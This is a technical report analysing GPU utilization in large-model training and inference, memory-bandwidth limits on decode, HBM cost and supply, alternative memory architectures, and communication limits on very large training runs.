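Ordinary workloads use less of a chip's peak speed than benchmarks do. In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) reviewed a group of large internal clusters at NVIDIA and found an average training MFU of about 20 percent over two weeks, below the 35 to 50 percent they consider healthy. Only about a fifth of the workloads had MFU data.

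### The denominator problem

The FP8 run of DeepSeek-V3 on GB200s used 21 percent of the chip's FP8 peak and 42 percent of its BF16 peak. Beam's MFU is also 21 percent, but it is measured against the BF16 peak, and Beam's throughput per GPU was less than half that of the DeepSeek-V3 run.

The BF16 convention can even produce values above 100 percent. Hu uses it for four-bit training and notes that it measures effective throughput rather than how busy the four-bit circuits are. Dividing by the FP4 peak has the opposite flaw, because part of the network still runs in BF16. A fairer denominator weights each peak by the share of operations in that format:

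mixed peak = 1 / (BF16 share / BF16 peak + FP4 share / FP4 peak)

Hu counts 57.9 billion operations per token. If attention runs in BF16, the most accurate recipe keeps about 37 percent of those operations in BF16, so its mixed peak is 4,760 TFLOP/s. The speeds in the earlier table then give these utilizations.

| Recipe on GB200 | TFLOP/s per GPU | Share of BF16 peak | Share of FP4 peak | Share of mixed peak |
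|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 1,089 | 44% | – | 44% |
| NVFP4, last four blocks in BF16 | 1,569 | 63% | 16% | 33% |
| MXFP4, fused kernels, Hadamard transform | 2,154 | 86% | 22% | 39% |

The MXFP4 run thus kept the chip almost as busy as the BF16 run did. It reached a low share of the FP4 peak largely because some of the work was not done in FP4.

Pedersen and colleagues avoid the choice of format by using counters on the chip. They multiply the share of clock cycles in which the tensor cores are active by the ratio of the actual clock speed to the maximum. The result includes recomputation and other operations that MFU leaves out, but it doesn't depend on a count of the operations the model needs. Such counts can be badly wrong. One job on 288 GPUs, training a model similar to DeepSeek's, had a reported MFU of 54 percent, while the counters showed 26 percent, because the software had miscounted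 the operations in a newer type of layer.

Smaller differences in counting are common. NVIDIA's throughput figures imply 261 billion operations per token for DeepSeek-V3. Reflection's rule of six operations per active weight would give 222 billion, presumably because it omits attention. The 21 percent of peak speed on GB200s would be 18 percent by that rule.

### Where the rest of the peak goes

Much of the running time goes to operations other than matrix multiplication, such as normalizing values or adding two lists of numbers. These do little arithmetic per byte of data moved, so memory bandwidth limits their speed. NVIDIA found that matrix multiplications took about 70 percent of the running time in Llama 3 405B but less than 50 percent in DeepSeek-V3. Sorting tokens by expert adds about 9 percent to a layer's running time, even after optimization.

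Matrix multiplications don't reach the peak either. GPUs process matrices in fixed-size tiles and fill incomplete tiles with zeros. Pedersen and colleagues measured 2 to 3 percent extra operations on average for large, well-aligned matrices, but sometimes more than 50 percent for matrices with fewer than 512 rows and columns. The advertised peak also assumes the chip's highest clock speed, which the chip often can't reach because of power and temperature limits.

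Small experts can also keep a chip below its peak speed because each one receives few tokens. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to eight of 256 experts, so a sequence of 4,096 tokens gives each expert only 128 on average. *LatentMoE* (2026) gives the GB200's memory bandwidth as 8 terabytes per second, which puts its BF16 ridge point at about 312 operations per byte. A batch of 128 tokens would therefore reach at most about 40 percent of the peak. NVIDIA spreads the experts over 64 GPUs, each with its own sequence, which raises the average to about 8,200 tokens per expert but requires tokens to travel between GPUs.

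Without optimization, this communication can take up to 60 percent of DeepSeek-V3's training time. Better communication software reduces that to 30 to 40 percent on H100s. NVIDIA then runs the remaining transfers during other calculations, so the GPUs wait on communication less than 5 percent of the time. However, the overlapping transfers occupy 20 of each GPU's processing blocks and make matrix multiplication about 20 percent less efficient. On GB200s, all 64 GPUs belong to one scale-up domain. Sending tokens to their experts takes 0.7 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 on H100s, so the overlap is unnecessary.

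Calculations can also delay communication. Reflection found that a normalization program used so many processing blocks that data transfers had to wait. Replacing the program shortened each training step by 10 percent.

Idle pipeline stages cause another loss. When engineers split a model's layers into stages on different GPUs, they divide each batch into microbatches and pass these through the stages in turn. At the beginning of a step, the last stages wait for the first microbatch to reach them. The backward pass runs through the stages in reverse, so the first stages have to wait for it in the middle of the step, and the last ones finish early and sit idle at the end. With p stages and m microbatches, a simple schedule leaves this share of the time idle:

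idle share = (p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

NVIDIA's H100 run has eight stages, and its batch settings imply 128 microbatches per pipeline, so the formula gives a loss of 5 percent. The GB200's larger memory allows four stages, which lowers it to 2 percent. NVIDIA reduces the loss further by giving each GPU several smaller stages. The loss grows if a laboratory adds GPUs without increasing the batch size, because each pipeline then receives fewer microbatches.

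Recomputation saves memory but adds arithmetic. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the work from six operations per weight per token to eight, so MFU cannot exceed 75 percent even if the arithmetic units never stop. NVIDIA's runs repeated only selected parts of the pass, and Beam's main training run used no recomputation.

Finally, the CPU has to start each program on the GPU, which takes several microseconds. Mixture-of-experts models run many small programs, and a faster GPU finishes each one sooner, so launching them takes a larger share of the total time. On GB200s, this launch overhead became the main bottleneck for DeepSeek-V3 in FP8. NVIDIA reduces it by recording sequences of programs and replaying each sequence as a unit.

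These losses overlap in time, so their percentages cannot simply be added up.

### Useful output over a whole run

MFU usually describes a run that is working normally. Beam reached 21 percent in that state but averaged 18 percent over all the steps it executed, because it ran slowly after each restart. It restarted 103 times in 21.9 days. After a restart, it took a median of 9.7 minutes to complete its first step, then a median of 34 minutes to return to 90 percent of its normal utilization. In 19 cases it crashed again before fully recovering.

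Reflection separately measured goodput, the share of elapsed time spent on steps that contributed to the final model, at 77 percent. Multiplying this share by the average MFU gives about 14 percent of peak speed over the whole period. An estimate from the 23.8 trillion training tokens gives 13 percent.

The unproductive 23 percent was five days. Reflection used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 of them. If each restart took the median time, the restarts would account for another 0.7 days. The remaining 2.6 days presumably went to longer outages and to redoing work done after the model was last saved. Goodput rose to 92 percent in the final fifth of the training steps, after engineers improved fault detection and changed how often they saved the model.

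Even the whole-run figure leaves out the spare GPUs. Reflection trained on 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack and kept the other eight in reserve, running less important jobs on them in the meantime.

### Why faster arithmetic lowers utilization

Amdahl's law gives the speedup of a whole program when only part of it becomes faster:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Here f is the share of time the part takes, and s is how much faster it becomes. If matrix work takes 40 percent of a training step and its speed doubles, the step speeds up by 1 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 1.25. Since the peak has doubled, utilization falls to 1.25/2, or 63 percent of its previous value. Each further doubling speeds up the step by less. The table assumes a starting MFU of 32 percent.

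| Speed of matrix work | Speed of the training step | MFU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 32% |
| 2 | 1.25 | 20% |
| 4 | 1.43 | 11% |
| 8 | 1.54 | 6% |

Even infinitely fast matrix units would make this step only 1.67 times as fast.

Switching from BF16 to FP8 on the same chip is a natural test because it doubles the peak speed. From the measured speedup, we can use Amdahl's law to calculate the share of running time that the faster arithmetic must have affected.

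| Model and chip | Measured speedup from FP8 | Implied share of time in matrix work |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B, H100 | 1.59 | 74% |
| GPT-3 175B, H100 | 1.46 | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V3, GB200 | 1.22 | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B, GB200 | 1.22 | 36% |

The first two rows use results from Patel and Nishball, and the last two use NVIDIA's. The implied shares are approximate because FP8 also reduces data movement and adds format conversions, but they agree with NVIDIA's direct measurements of about 70 percent for Llama 3 405B and less than 50 percent for DeepSeek-V3. Mixture-of-experts models use fewer operations, but they also gain less from faster arithmetic.

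### Utilization across chip generations

Utilization has held up fairly well when the format stays the same. For DeepSeek-V3 in FP8, it rose from 19 percent on H100s to 21 percent on GB200s and 25 percent on GB300s. The GB300 has the same FP8 peak as the GB200, so its higher utilization must come from other improvements, probably including its larger memory. For Qwen3-235B in BF16, utilization fell from 32 percent on H100s to 30 percent on GB200s.

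Software also improves during a chip's lifetime. Patel and Nishball followed GPT-3 training on 128 H100s through 2024 and found that newer versions of NVIDIA's software alone raised MFU from 34 to 54 percent in BF16 and from 29.5 to 39.5 percent in FP8. The gains then slowed, at least for a smaller Llama model, which improved only slightly between November 2024 and April 2025.

Utilization falls mainly when labs adopt narrower number formats or mixture-of-experts models. If a lab moved from a dense model in BF16 on H100s to DeepSeek-V3 in FP8 on GB200s, its model FLOPs utilization (MFU) would drop from 54 to 21 percent, even though its throughput per GPU would nearly double.

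Rubin is likely to continue the decline. *Mixture-of-Kittens* (2026), which presents faster software for mixtures of experts, notes that Rubin has 3.5 times the FP8 throughput of the GB300 but only 1.67 times the bandwidth between GPUs in a rack. In the FP8 run of DeepSeek-V3 on GB200s, matrix work took about 22 percent of the time, by the calculation above. If matrix work became 3.5 times as fast and everything else 1.67 times as fast, the run would speed up by a factor of 1.9 and its MFU would fall from 21 to 11 percent. Better software or a larger gain in memory bandwidth would make the drop smaller.

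### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes successful behavior more likely. The model must generate its attempts one token at a time, which uses little of a chip's peak speed. Generation also needs most of the chips. Reflection used about 10,500 GB300s for Beam's reinforcement learning, with 3.9 to 5.4 GPUs generating text for each one training the model.

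This ratio allows a rough estimate of utilization. Generating a token takes about a third as many operations as training on it. If every token is generated once and trained on once, a GPU that generates text does only 1/12 to 1/16 as much useful arithmetic as one that trains. Average utilization across all the GPUs is then 21 to 27 percent of the training GPUs' utilization. Even if the training GPUs had matched the 21 percent utilization of Beam's main training run, the average would have been only 4 to 6 percent. The estimate leaves out attempts that Reflection discarded and the extra work of reading prompts and tool output.

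The training GPUs probably fell short of that 21 percent, because Beam's reinforcement learning used long texts and full recomputation. When Reflection lengthened the context to 32,000 tokens in an intermediate phase of ordinary training, MFU fell to 13.7 percent, and at 512,000 tokens it was 7.7 percent. Part of this decline is due to how Reflection calculates MFU. Its count of operations omits attention, which takes a growing share of the work as texts get longer.

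Uneven sequence lengths also lower utilization. NVIDIA reports that the average sequence in a batch is often a quarter to a half as long as the longest. Engineers can pack short sequences together to avoid wasting space, but this doesn't balance the work. One sequence of 128,000 tokens needs four times as much arithmetic for attention as four sequences of 32,000 combined, so the GPUs with the shorter sequences finish early and wait. As laboratories use more of their computing power for reinforcement learning, utilization across their fleets will tend to fall.

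### The ceiling on further gains

If a run has utilization u, better software can speed it up by at most a factor of 1/u. At 21 percent utilization, this limit is 4.8. But a run that spends time on communication and memory-bound operations cannot reach 100 percent, so a more realistic limit is the best utilization measured in a similar case, divided by u.

| Starting point | MFU | Limit 1/u | Best comparable figure | Realistic gain |
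|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, H100, BF16 | 41% | 2.4× | 54%, same model in benchmarks | 1.3× |
| DeepSeek-V3, GB200, FP8 | 21% | 4.8× | 43%, dense model on H100s | 2× |
| Beam, GB300, BF16 | 21% | 4.8× | 33%, DeepSeek-V3 on GB200s, by Reflection's method | 1.5× |
| Average job in NVIDIA's review | 20% | 5× | 35–50%, NVIDIA's healthy range | 1.8–2.5× |

The factor of 2 for DeepSeek-V3 is optimistic because it comes from a comparison with a dense model, which has no experts to route tokens to. The comparison for Beam favors NVIDIA's run, which used far fewer GPUs and artificially balanced experts. Beam could also have gained up to 1.4-fold from better reliability, if restarts had not slowed it down and its goodput had been 92 percent from the start. Matching the speed of NVIDIA's run and achieving this reliability would together about double Beam's useful output.

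Changing the model can raise these limits. With wider layers or larger experts, a chip would spend more of its time on matrix multiplication, but this helps only if the model doesn't need correspondingly more operations to reach the same quality.

The energy savings would be smaller than the savings in time. Enskat and Wiesner trained small models on six older GPUs and found that power rises roughly linearly with MFU, from a high starting level. With one sequence per batch, MFU was about 1 percent, but the chips drew about 60 percent of the power they used with 128 sequences, when MFU was 28 to 44 percent. If that linear trend continued, doubling MFU from 35 to 70 percent would raise power by about 40 percent. The chip would then finish in half the time but do only 1.4 times as much useful work per joule.

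## The memory wall

Decode speed depends mainly on memory bandwidth, which has grown more slowly than peak throughput. Engineers call this widening gap the memory wall. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that the 64-bit throughput of NVIDIA's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold.

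### Decode on a current machine

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models how fast a GB200 rack could run Kimi K2.6, an open mixture-of-experts model with a trillion weights, 32 billion of which are active for each token. The rack's 72 GPUs have a combined memory bandwidth of 576 terabytes per second and a peak of 720 PFLOP/s in FP4. At four bits per weight, all the weights take up 500 gigabytes and the active ones take up 16 gigabytes. Each user's cache is about 265 megabytes at a context of 8,500 tokens, or 31 kilobytes per token.

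Dividing the rack's bandwidth by the data it reads per generated token gives a ceiling on its speed.

| Users | Context, tokens | Weights read per step, GB | Caches read per step, GB | GB per generated token | Ceiling for the rack, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,500 | 16 | 0.27 | 16.3 | 35,000 |
| 870 | 8,500 | 500 | 231 | 0.84 | 690,000 |
| 10,000 | 8,500 | 500 | 2,650 | 0.32 | 1,800,000 |
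| 870 | 128,000 | 500 | 3,470 | 4.6 | 130,000 |

The memory bandwidth of one GPU would allow a single user about 490 tokens per second, although the weights only fit on three or more GPUs. The whole rack's bandwidth would allow 35,000 tokens per second, but the rack could never reach that speed. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same architecture, and found a fixed delay of about five milliseconds per step from communication, software and uneven routing. That delay alone limits one user to 200 steps per second, so a single user with the whole rack would be limited by the delay long before memory bandwidth mattered.

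Each user needs a separate cache, so the rack cannot exceed about 2.2 million tokens per second at this context length, however many users share it. At 128,000 tokens, the caches of 870 users account for 87 percent of the traffic. The caches also take up memory, which has room for only about 3,200 of them after the weights.

For the weight multiplications alone, arithmetic becomes the limit at a batch of about 9,800 users. A dense four-bit model would need only about 310, but Kimi K2.6 activates one weight in 31 for each token, so it needs 31 times as many users to keep the chips equally busy. Once the caches are included, decode never becomes compute-bound, because each token's arithmetic takes about 0.3 microseconds of the rack's time, while reading the user's cache takes 0.46.

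Operators can use the idle arithmetic units to process other users' prompts during decode, a technique called chunked prefill. With prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, Epoch AI finds that arithmetic becomes the limit at about 870 users. This assumes 0.5 microseconds of arithmetic per generated token, and the 0.3 that Epoch AI gives elsewhere would raise the figure to about 1,090. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, arithmetic becomes the limit at 130 users, because the arithmetic for attention grows with the square of the prompt length. At 870 users in the first case, running prefill and decode one after the other would take 1.67 times as long as overlapping them.

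Real systems fall well short of these ceilings. In Epoch AI's fit, they reach 65 percent of peak arithmetic speed but only 30 percent of peak memory bandwidth, although the bandwidth figure also includes time spent moving data between GPUs. With these corrections, a rack would produce about 400,000 tokens per second for the shorter prompts. This estimate is partly an extrapolation, because the fastest tests used much less than a full rack. Software that reached 60 percent of peak bandwidth would nearly double decode speed wherever memory is the limit.

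### Operations per byte across generations

The table gives each chip's ridge point in operations per byte, based on its peak dense throughput. The last column converts the ridge point into the number of tokens that must share each read of the weights before arithmetic, rather than memory bandwidth, becomes the limit. This conversion leaves out scale factors and other memory traffic.

| Chip and format | Peak, PFLOP/s | Bandwidth, TB/s | Operations per byte | Tokens per reading of the weights |
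|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, BF16 | 0.99 | 3.35 | 295 | 295 |
| GB200, BF16 | 2.5 | 8 | 312 | 312 |
| GB200, FP4 | 10 | 8 | 1,250 | 312 |
| GB300, FP4 | 15 | 8 | 1,875 | 469 |
| Rubin as announced, FP4 | 35 | 22 | 1,590 | 398 |
| Rubin as now listed, FP4 | 35 | 19.2 | 1,820 | 456 |
| Rubin as now listed, BF16 | 4 | 19.2 | 208 | 208 |

Measured in tokens, the requirement barely changed from the H100 to the GB200, then rose by about half with the GB300 and Rubin. The rise from 295 operations per byte to 1,250 mostly reflects the move from 16-bit to four-bit weights, because a byte holds four times as many four-bit weights.

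*LatentMoE* gives a much higher requirement because its formula counts a full byte for each four-bit number. It calculates that each Qwen3-235B expert needs 1,418 tokens to keep a GB200 busy. Counting half a byte per number lowers the requirement to 434 tokens. The paper puts typical batches at a few hundred tokens per expert when users need fast responses, so the experts are usually still memory-bound, but by a much smaller margin than the paper's formula implies.

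Rubin has 2.4 times the bandwidth of the GB200, so memory-bound decode should speed up by about as much, even though peak FP4 throughput rises 3.5-fold. NVIDIA originally promised more bandwidth, and by January 2026 it was advertising 22 terabytes per second. That requires 10.7 gigabits per second on each of a stack's 2,048 data pins. The HBM4 standard specifies eight, which would give Rubin's eight stacks 16.4 terabytes per second, so NVIDIA had asked its suppliers for faster memory. TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, reported that NVIDIA's demands had forced all three suppliers to modify their designs. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, expected the first shipments to reach only about 20 terabytes per second.

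NVIDIA lowered Rubin's listed memory bandwidth to 19.2 terabytes per second in early September without giving a reason, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*. Most likely, too few memory stacks ran at the higher speed. The new bandwidth requires 9.4 gigabits per second per pin, so more of the suppliers' output should qualify. For its eight-GPU servers, NVIDIA cut the bandwidth further, to about 16 terabytes per second for each Rubin. TechRadar's figures for those servers work out to about 2,080 FP4 operations per byte.

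This is a limit on what suppliers can deliver in volume, and other chip designs may avoid it. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect* lists AMD's competing MI455X with 23.3 terabytes per second of bandwidth and 432 gigabytes of memory, compared with 288 gigabytes for Nvidia's Rubin. Both companies' bandwidth figures are specifications, not measurements.

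### What HBM costs in money and energy

Memory is the largest expense in an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that its share of component costs rose from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025, though the later figure has an outer range of 54 to 73 percent. The logic dies, which contain the arithmetic units, accounted for only 13 percent. These figures exclude networking, cooling and everything else outside the chip and its board. Doubling bandwidth by doubling the number of memory stacks would raise component costs by about 63 percent, plus the cost of a larger package. Doubling the logic would add only about 13 percent, which helps explain why peak throughput grows faster than bandwidth.

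The total memory bandwidth of all AI chips sold since 2022 grew about 4.1-fold a year and reached 70 million terabytes per second by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Most of that growth came from selling more chips. Bandwidth per GPU rose by a factor of 2.4 from the H100 (2022) to the GB300 (2025), or about 1.3-fold a year. Epoch AI also finds that HBM and advanced packaging, rather than logic dies, held back chip production in 2025. The four largest AI chip designers used around 90 percent of the world's HBM supply by value but only 12 percent of its advanced logic production.

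HBM is also getting more expensive. Ma and Patterson report that its price per unit of bandwidth rose by 35 percent between 2023 and 2025. For ordinary DDR4 memory, the same measure fell by more than half between 2022 and 2025, although all memory prices surged in 2026. TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) forecasts that HBM shipments, measured in bits, will grow by 50 to 60 percent in 2027 but still fall short of demand, and that prices will rise. NVIDIA is therefore considering shorter memory stacks for Rubin Ultra, the next version of the chip. Shorter stacks reduce the memory on each GPU but let NVIDIA ship more GPUs.

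Reading data from memory also takes a lot of energy compared with arithmetic. Ma and Patterson give a rough figure of 40 watts for an HBM4 stack that delivers 1,638 gigabytes per second, which is about 3 picojoules per bit. Chu and colleagues put Rubin's power at 1,800 to 2,300 watts, so the whole chip uses 0.05 to 0.07 picojoules per FP4 operation at its peak. Reading one bit therefore takes as much energy as about 50 operations, and reading a four-bit weight as much as about 200. Each token requires only two operations with that weight, so about 100 tokens must share each read before the arithmetic uses as much energy as the memory.

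New generations of HBM improve bandwidth more than power efficiency. Tom's Hardware's *Micron enters high-volume production of HBM4 for Nvidia Vera Rubin* reports Micron's claim that its HBM4 has 2.3 times the bandwidth of its previous generation but only slightly more than 20 percent better power efficiency. At full speed, HBM4 would therefore draw about 1.9 times as much power.

Golden, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The xPU-athalon*, measured how much power several accelerators draw during decode. NVIDIA's GPUs drew 45 to 60 percent of their rated power. AMD's MI300 and chips from the startups Cerebras and SambaNova drew 75 to 100 percent. Reducing memory traffic can therefore save energy both by avoiding the reads and by finishing the work sooner.

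### Reading less for each token

Kimi K2.6 already compresses its cache using multi-head latent attention. In ordinary attention, each attention head (one of many parallel copies of the calculation) stores its own key and value for every token, often with 128 numbers in each. Multi-head latent attention instead stores one vector of about 512 numbers per token, which all the heads share. In a model with 64 heads, this makes the cache about 32 times smaller. It also requires three to four times as much arithmetic for attention during decode, which is worthwhile when the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle, waiting for memory.

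Sparse attention goes further by reading only the parts of the cache that seem most relevant to the next token. If it read a tenth of the cache, total traffic in the example with 870 users would fall 4.7-fold at a context of 128,000 tokens but only 1.4-fold at 8,500. These are upper bounds, because the chip must also work out which parts to read. The model can also miss a detail it needs, and the system usually has to keep the whole cache in memory because later tokens may need other parts of it.

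*LatentMoE* reduces the memory traffic from loading weights. It compresses each token's vector before sending it to the experts, so the experts' weight matrices can be smaller by the same factor. NVIDIA's recommended version uses the saving to run more experts per token rather than to speed up inference. This keeps memory traffic about the same but makes the model more accurate, so the gain is in capability per operation. NVIDIA tested the design on models with up to 95 billion weights and then adopted it for Nemotron 3 Super and Ultra.

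Speculative decoding reduces how often the main model has to run. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass, reading its weights and the user's cache once instead of once per token. According to Epoch AI, the best versions triple decode throughput at a fixed batch size. The method does not speed up prefill, so total throughput rises only 1.6-fold to 2-fold. It uses the same idle arithmetic units as larger batches and chunked prefill. Once those units are busy, checking extra tokens no longer raises throughput, so multiplying the gains from the three techniques would overstate their combined effect.

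### Separate chips for prefill and decode

Prefill needs very little memory bandwidth. In Epoch AI's model, processing 870 prompts of 8,000 tokens keeps the rack's arithmetic units busy for about 870 milliseconds, while reading the weights and writing the caches takes little more than one millisecond. A chip that handles only prefill could therefore use cheaper, slower memory.

NVIDIA planned such a chip, the Rubin CPX, with GDDR7 memory instead of HBM. GDDR7 costs less per gigabyte and doesn't need HBM's advanced packaging. But Chu and colleagues report that NVIDIA began exploring versions with HBM after the price of conventional memory rose sharply. Long-term contracts had kept HBM prices steadier, so much of the expected saving from GDDR7 disappeared.

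Separate chips for prompts and answers also have to compete with chunked prefill, which already gets up to 1.67 times the throughput from a shared chip. They help most when an operator needs fast responses or when the mix of prompts and answers leaves part of a shared chip idle. The operator can buy the two kinds of chip in different proportions, but must move each user's cache from one to the other.

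### Memory closer to the arithmetic

Two startups, Cerebras and Groq, built their chips around the fast memory on the processor itself (SRAM), which holds far less than HBM. Golden and colleagues found that Groq's chip ran some individual operations up to 300 times as fast as an H100, but this advantage appeared mainly at small scale. Llama 3.1 70B needs between 2 and 576 accelerators to hold it, depending on the platform, and sending data between them takes time. When Golden and colleagues modeled decode for one user with a context of 128,000 tokens, Groq's chip was among the best options only if they left out this communication time.

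Ma and Patterson consider SRAM-only chips insufficient and note that both companies later had to add external memory. SRAM may do better as part of a larger system. NVIDIA now offers racks of Groq chips to work beside its Rubin racks, and projects up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt on selected workloads for models with trillions of weights.

Another approach is to stack processors and memory vertically, which shortens the wires between them. Ma and Patterson describe two versions. The first places arithmetic units in the base layer of an HBM stack, which leaves bandwidth unchanged but uses a third to a half of the power. The second, a custom design with denser vertical connections, could also raise bandwidth. They estimate that processors near memory, a broader class that includes both versions, deliver two to five times the standard bandwidth per watt.

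Heat is the main obstacle, because a stack has less surface through which to shed it. Decode needs little arithmetic, so designers can run the stacked processors slowly and at low voltage, but such a chip would be poor at prefill.

Processors inside the memory dies could reach five to ten times the standard bandwidth per watt. However, software would have to divide a model into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes that rarely interact. With processors placed near the memory instead, the pieces could be 16 to 32 gigabytes, and Ma and Patterson judge this approach more practical for data centers.

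High-bandwidth flash makes memory larger instead of faster. It stacks flash chips, the kind used in solid-state drives, in the same way as HBM.

| | HBM4 stack | High-bandwidth flash stack |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 48 GB | 512 GB |
| Read bandwidth | 1,638 GB/s | 1,638 GB/s |
| Power | 40 W | Under 80 W |
| Read delay | 10–100 nanoseconds | Thousands of nanoseconds |
| Smallest read | 32 bytes | 4,096 bytes |

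One flash stack could hold all of Kimi K2.6's weights. By the same arithmetic, it could read the active weights about 100 times per second for a single user, but reading all 500 gigabytes for a large batch would take 0.3 seconds, so a rack would still need many stacks to serve many users quickly. Flash also wears out with repeated writing, so it suits weights and reference documents but not a cache that grows with every token. Its main benefit would be fitting a very large model on fewer chips, which reduces communication between them. Ma and Patterson's figures are rough estimates for a technology still in development.

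### Weights fixed in silicon

The extreme case is a chip whose circuits contain the weights of one trained model, so it never reads them from external memory. The startup Taalas takes this approach. The savings depend on the share of memory traffic that comes from the weights.

| Workload for Kimi K2.6 | GB per token from memory | GB per token with fixed weights | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 user, 8,500 tokens of context | 16.3 | 0.27 | 61× |
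| 870 users, 8,500 tokens | 0.84 | 0.27 | 3.2× |
| 870 users, 128,000 tokens | 4.6 | 4.0 | 1.1× |

The cache differs for every user and changes with every token, so nobody can build it into the chip in advance. A service with many users and long documents would hardly benefit, while one that needs the fastest possible answers for a few users could gain a lot.

Large models would also need a lot of silicon. At one transistor per bit, storing a trillion four-bit weights would take four trillion transistors, as many as in 12 Rubin GPUs, not counting the arithmetic units or the cache. Models with a few billion weights are easier to build this way.

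Fixing the weights in the chip makes it less flexible, because a laboratory cannot then load a better model or retrain the weights to correct a fault. Suppose a GPU and a fixed chip cost the same, but the GPU stays useful for five years while a better model makes the fixed chip obsolete after one. The fixed chip must then do five times as much work per year to repay its price. In the example, only the single-user workload offers a large enough reduction in memory traffic, and even there, delays outside memory could prevent a fivefold gain in speed.

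## Communication limits in very large training runs

When thousands of chips train one model, they have to exchange data constantly, and each chip exchanges more data per arithmetic operation as engineers divide the work more finely. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculates how large a three-month run can get before these transfers leave the chips idle. On H100-era technology, utilization starts to fall at about 10²⁸ FLOP, and a run much beyond 10³¹ FLOP is impossible at any utilization.

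### Four ways to divide the work

Data parallelism gives each group of chips a full copy of the model and a different share of the batch. At the end of each step, the groups add up their gradients in an exchange called an all-reduce, so that every copy gets the same update. Each chip receives about two numbers for every gradient it holds, regardless of how many chips take part.

Tensor parallelism splits the weight matrices across chips. Each chip then computes only part of each result, so the chips must add up their partial sums within every layer before the next layer can start.

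Pipeline parallelism, which puts different layers on different chips, sends little data because each stage passes on only the output of its last layer. A newer schedule eliminates the stages' idle time by postponing the calculation of weight gradients, which no other stage depends on. This schedule needs about twice as many microbatches as stages.

Expert parallelism spreads the experts of a mixture-of-experts model over different chips.

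The formulas of Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show how much the traffic differs. An example is a model of 100 blocks, each with two weight matrices of 12,288 by 49,152, or 120 billion weights in total. It trains on four million tokens per step, and engineers split it eight ways using a single method.

| Method | What the chips exchange | How often | Numbers moved per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | Outputs of a stage's last layer | At each stage boundary | 0.7 trillion |
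| Data | Gradients of all weights | Once per step | 1.7 trillion |
| Expert (eight experts per block, one per token) | Token vectors | In every block | 8.5 trillion |
| Tensor | Partial sums | In every block | 138 trillion |

Models that use several experts per token send more data between GPUs. According to NVIDIA, the amount each GPU sends is roughly its number of tokens times the number of experts per token times the length of a token's vector, and the results then travel back. This volume levels off as engineers spread the experts over more GPUs, but more of it has to cross the links between servers, which have about a tenth of the bandwidth of the links within a server.

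Large training runs combine several ways of dividing work among chips. If network traffic were the only constraint, the best way to use 16 times as many chips would be to split the matrices into four times as many pieces and double both the number of copies of the model and the number of pipeline stages.

### Critical batch size

Data and pipeline parallelism both divide the batch, so a larger batch lets more chips work at once. But the benefit runs out at some point. A step needs enough data to estimate which way the weights should move, and further data only refines an estimate that is already good. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a formula that OpenAI researchers proposed in 2018:

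progress per step = maximum progress / (1 + critical batch size / batch size)

At the critical batch size, a training step makes half of the maximum possible progress. Doubling the batch raises this to two-thirds, so the step uses twice the data to make only a third more progress.

The critical batch size grows as the model improves, because a better model's remaining errors take more examples to detect. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate from this argument that it grows with the sixth root of training compute, so a millionfold increase in compute would allow batches only ten times as large. Researchers at DeepSeek reported much faster growth, close to the cube root, although they trained many of their models on more data than is optimal for their size. If the critical batch size is about four million tokens at 3 × 10²³ FLOP, it would reach 24 million tokens at 10²⁸ FLOP under the sixth-root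 rule and about 126 million under the DeepSeek rule.

### Why utilization falls near 10²⁸ FLOP

The simplified derivation assumes a dense model with 100 blocks, a batch of four million tokens, a three-month run and 20 training tokens per weight. Training a model with N weights then takes 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², FLOP.

The links between servers are the tightest bottleneck, so Erdil and Schneider-Joseph treat a server with eight H100s as one processor. Suppose each server holds a square piece of a weight matrix, d numbers on a side, and processes b tokens at a time. For both layers of a block, forward and backward, it performs 6d²b multiply-adds and receives 8db numbers from other servers. Halving d therefore cuts the arithmetic to a quarter but the traffic only to a half. The two take equal time when

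d = 4C / (3 × network bandwidth)

where C is the server's multiply-adds per second and bandwidth is in numbers per second. With C at 3.96 × 10¹⁵ and a network that delivers 2 × 10¹¹ numbers per second, d is about 26,400. A smaller piece would leave the server waiting for the network.

Memory bandwidth sets a minimum for b. The server must read and rewrite the gradients of its piece for every microbatch, so each microbatch needs about 590 tokens to keep the server's arithmetic units busy.

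These two minimums limit how many servers can share the work. For a model with 12.5 trillion weights, the count is as follows.

| Dimension | Calculation | Number of parts |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | One block per pipeline stage | 100 |
| Width | 62 billion weights per matrix / 26,400² | 89 |
| Batch | 4 million tokens / 200 microbatches / 590 | 34 |

Multiplying the parts gives about 300,000 servers, or 2.4 million GPUs. At peak speed, they would perform about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three months, the amount a model of this size needs.

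As training runs grow, the number of servers they need rises faster than the number they can use efficiently. Quadrupling the compute doubles the optimal number of weights, which doubles the number of servers that can work efficiently, but the run needs four times as many servers to finish in the same time. Each server then works on a smaller piece and spends more of its time waiting for data.

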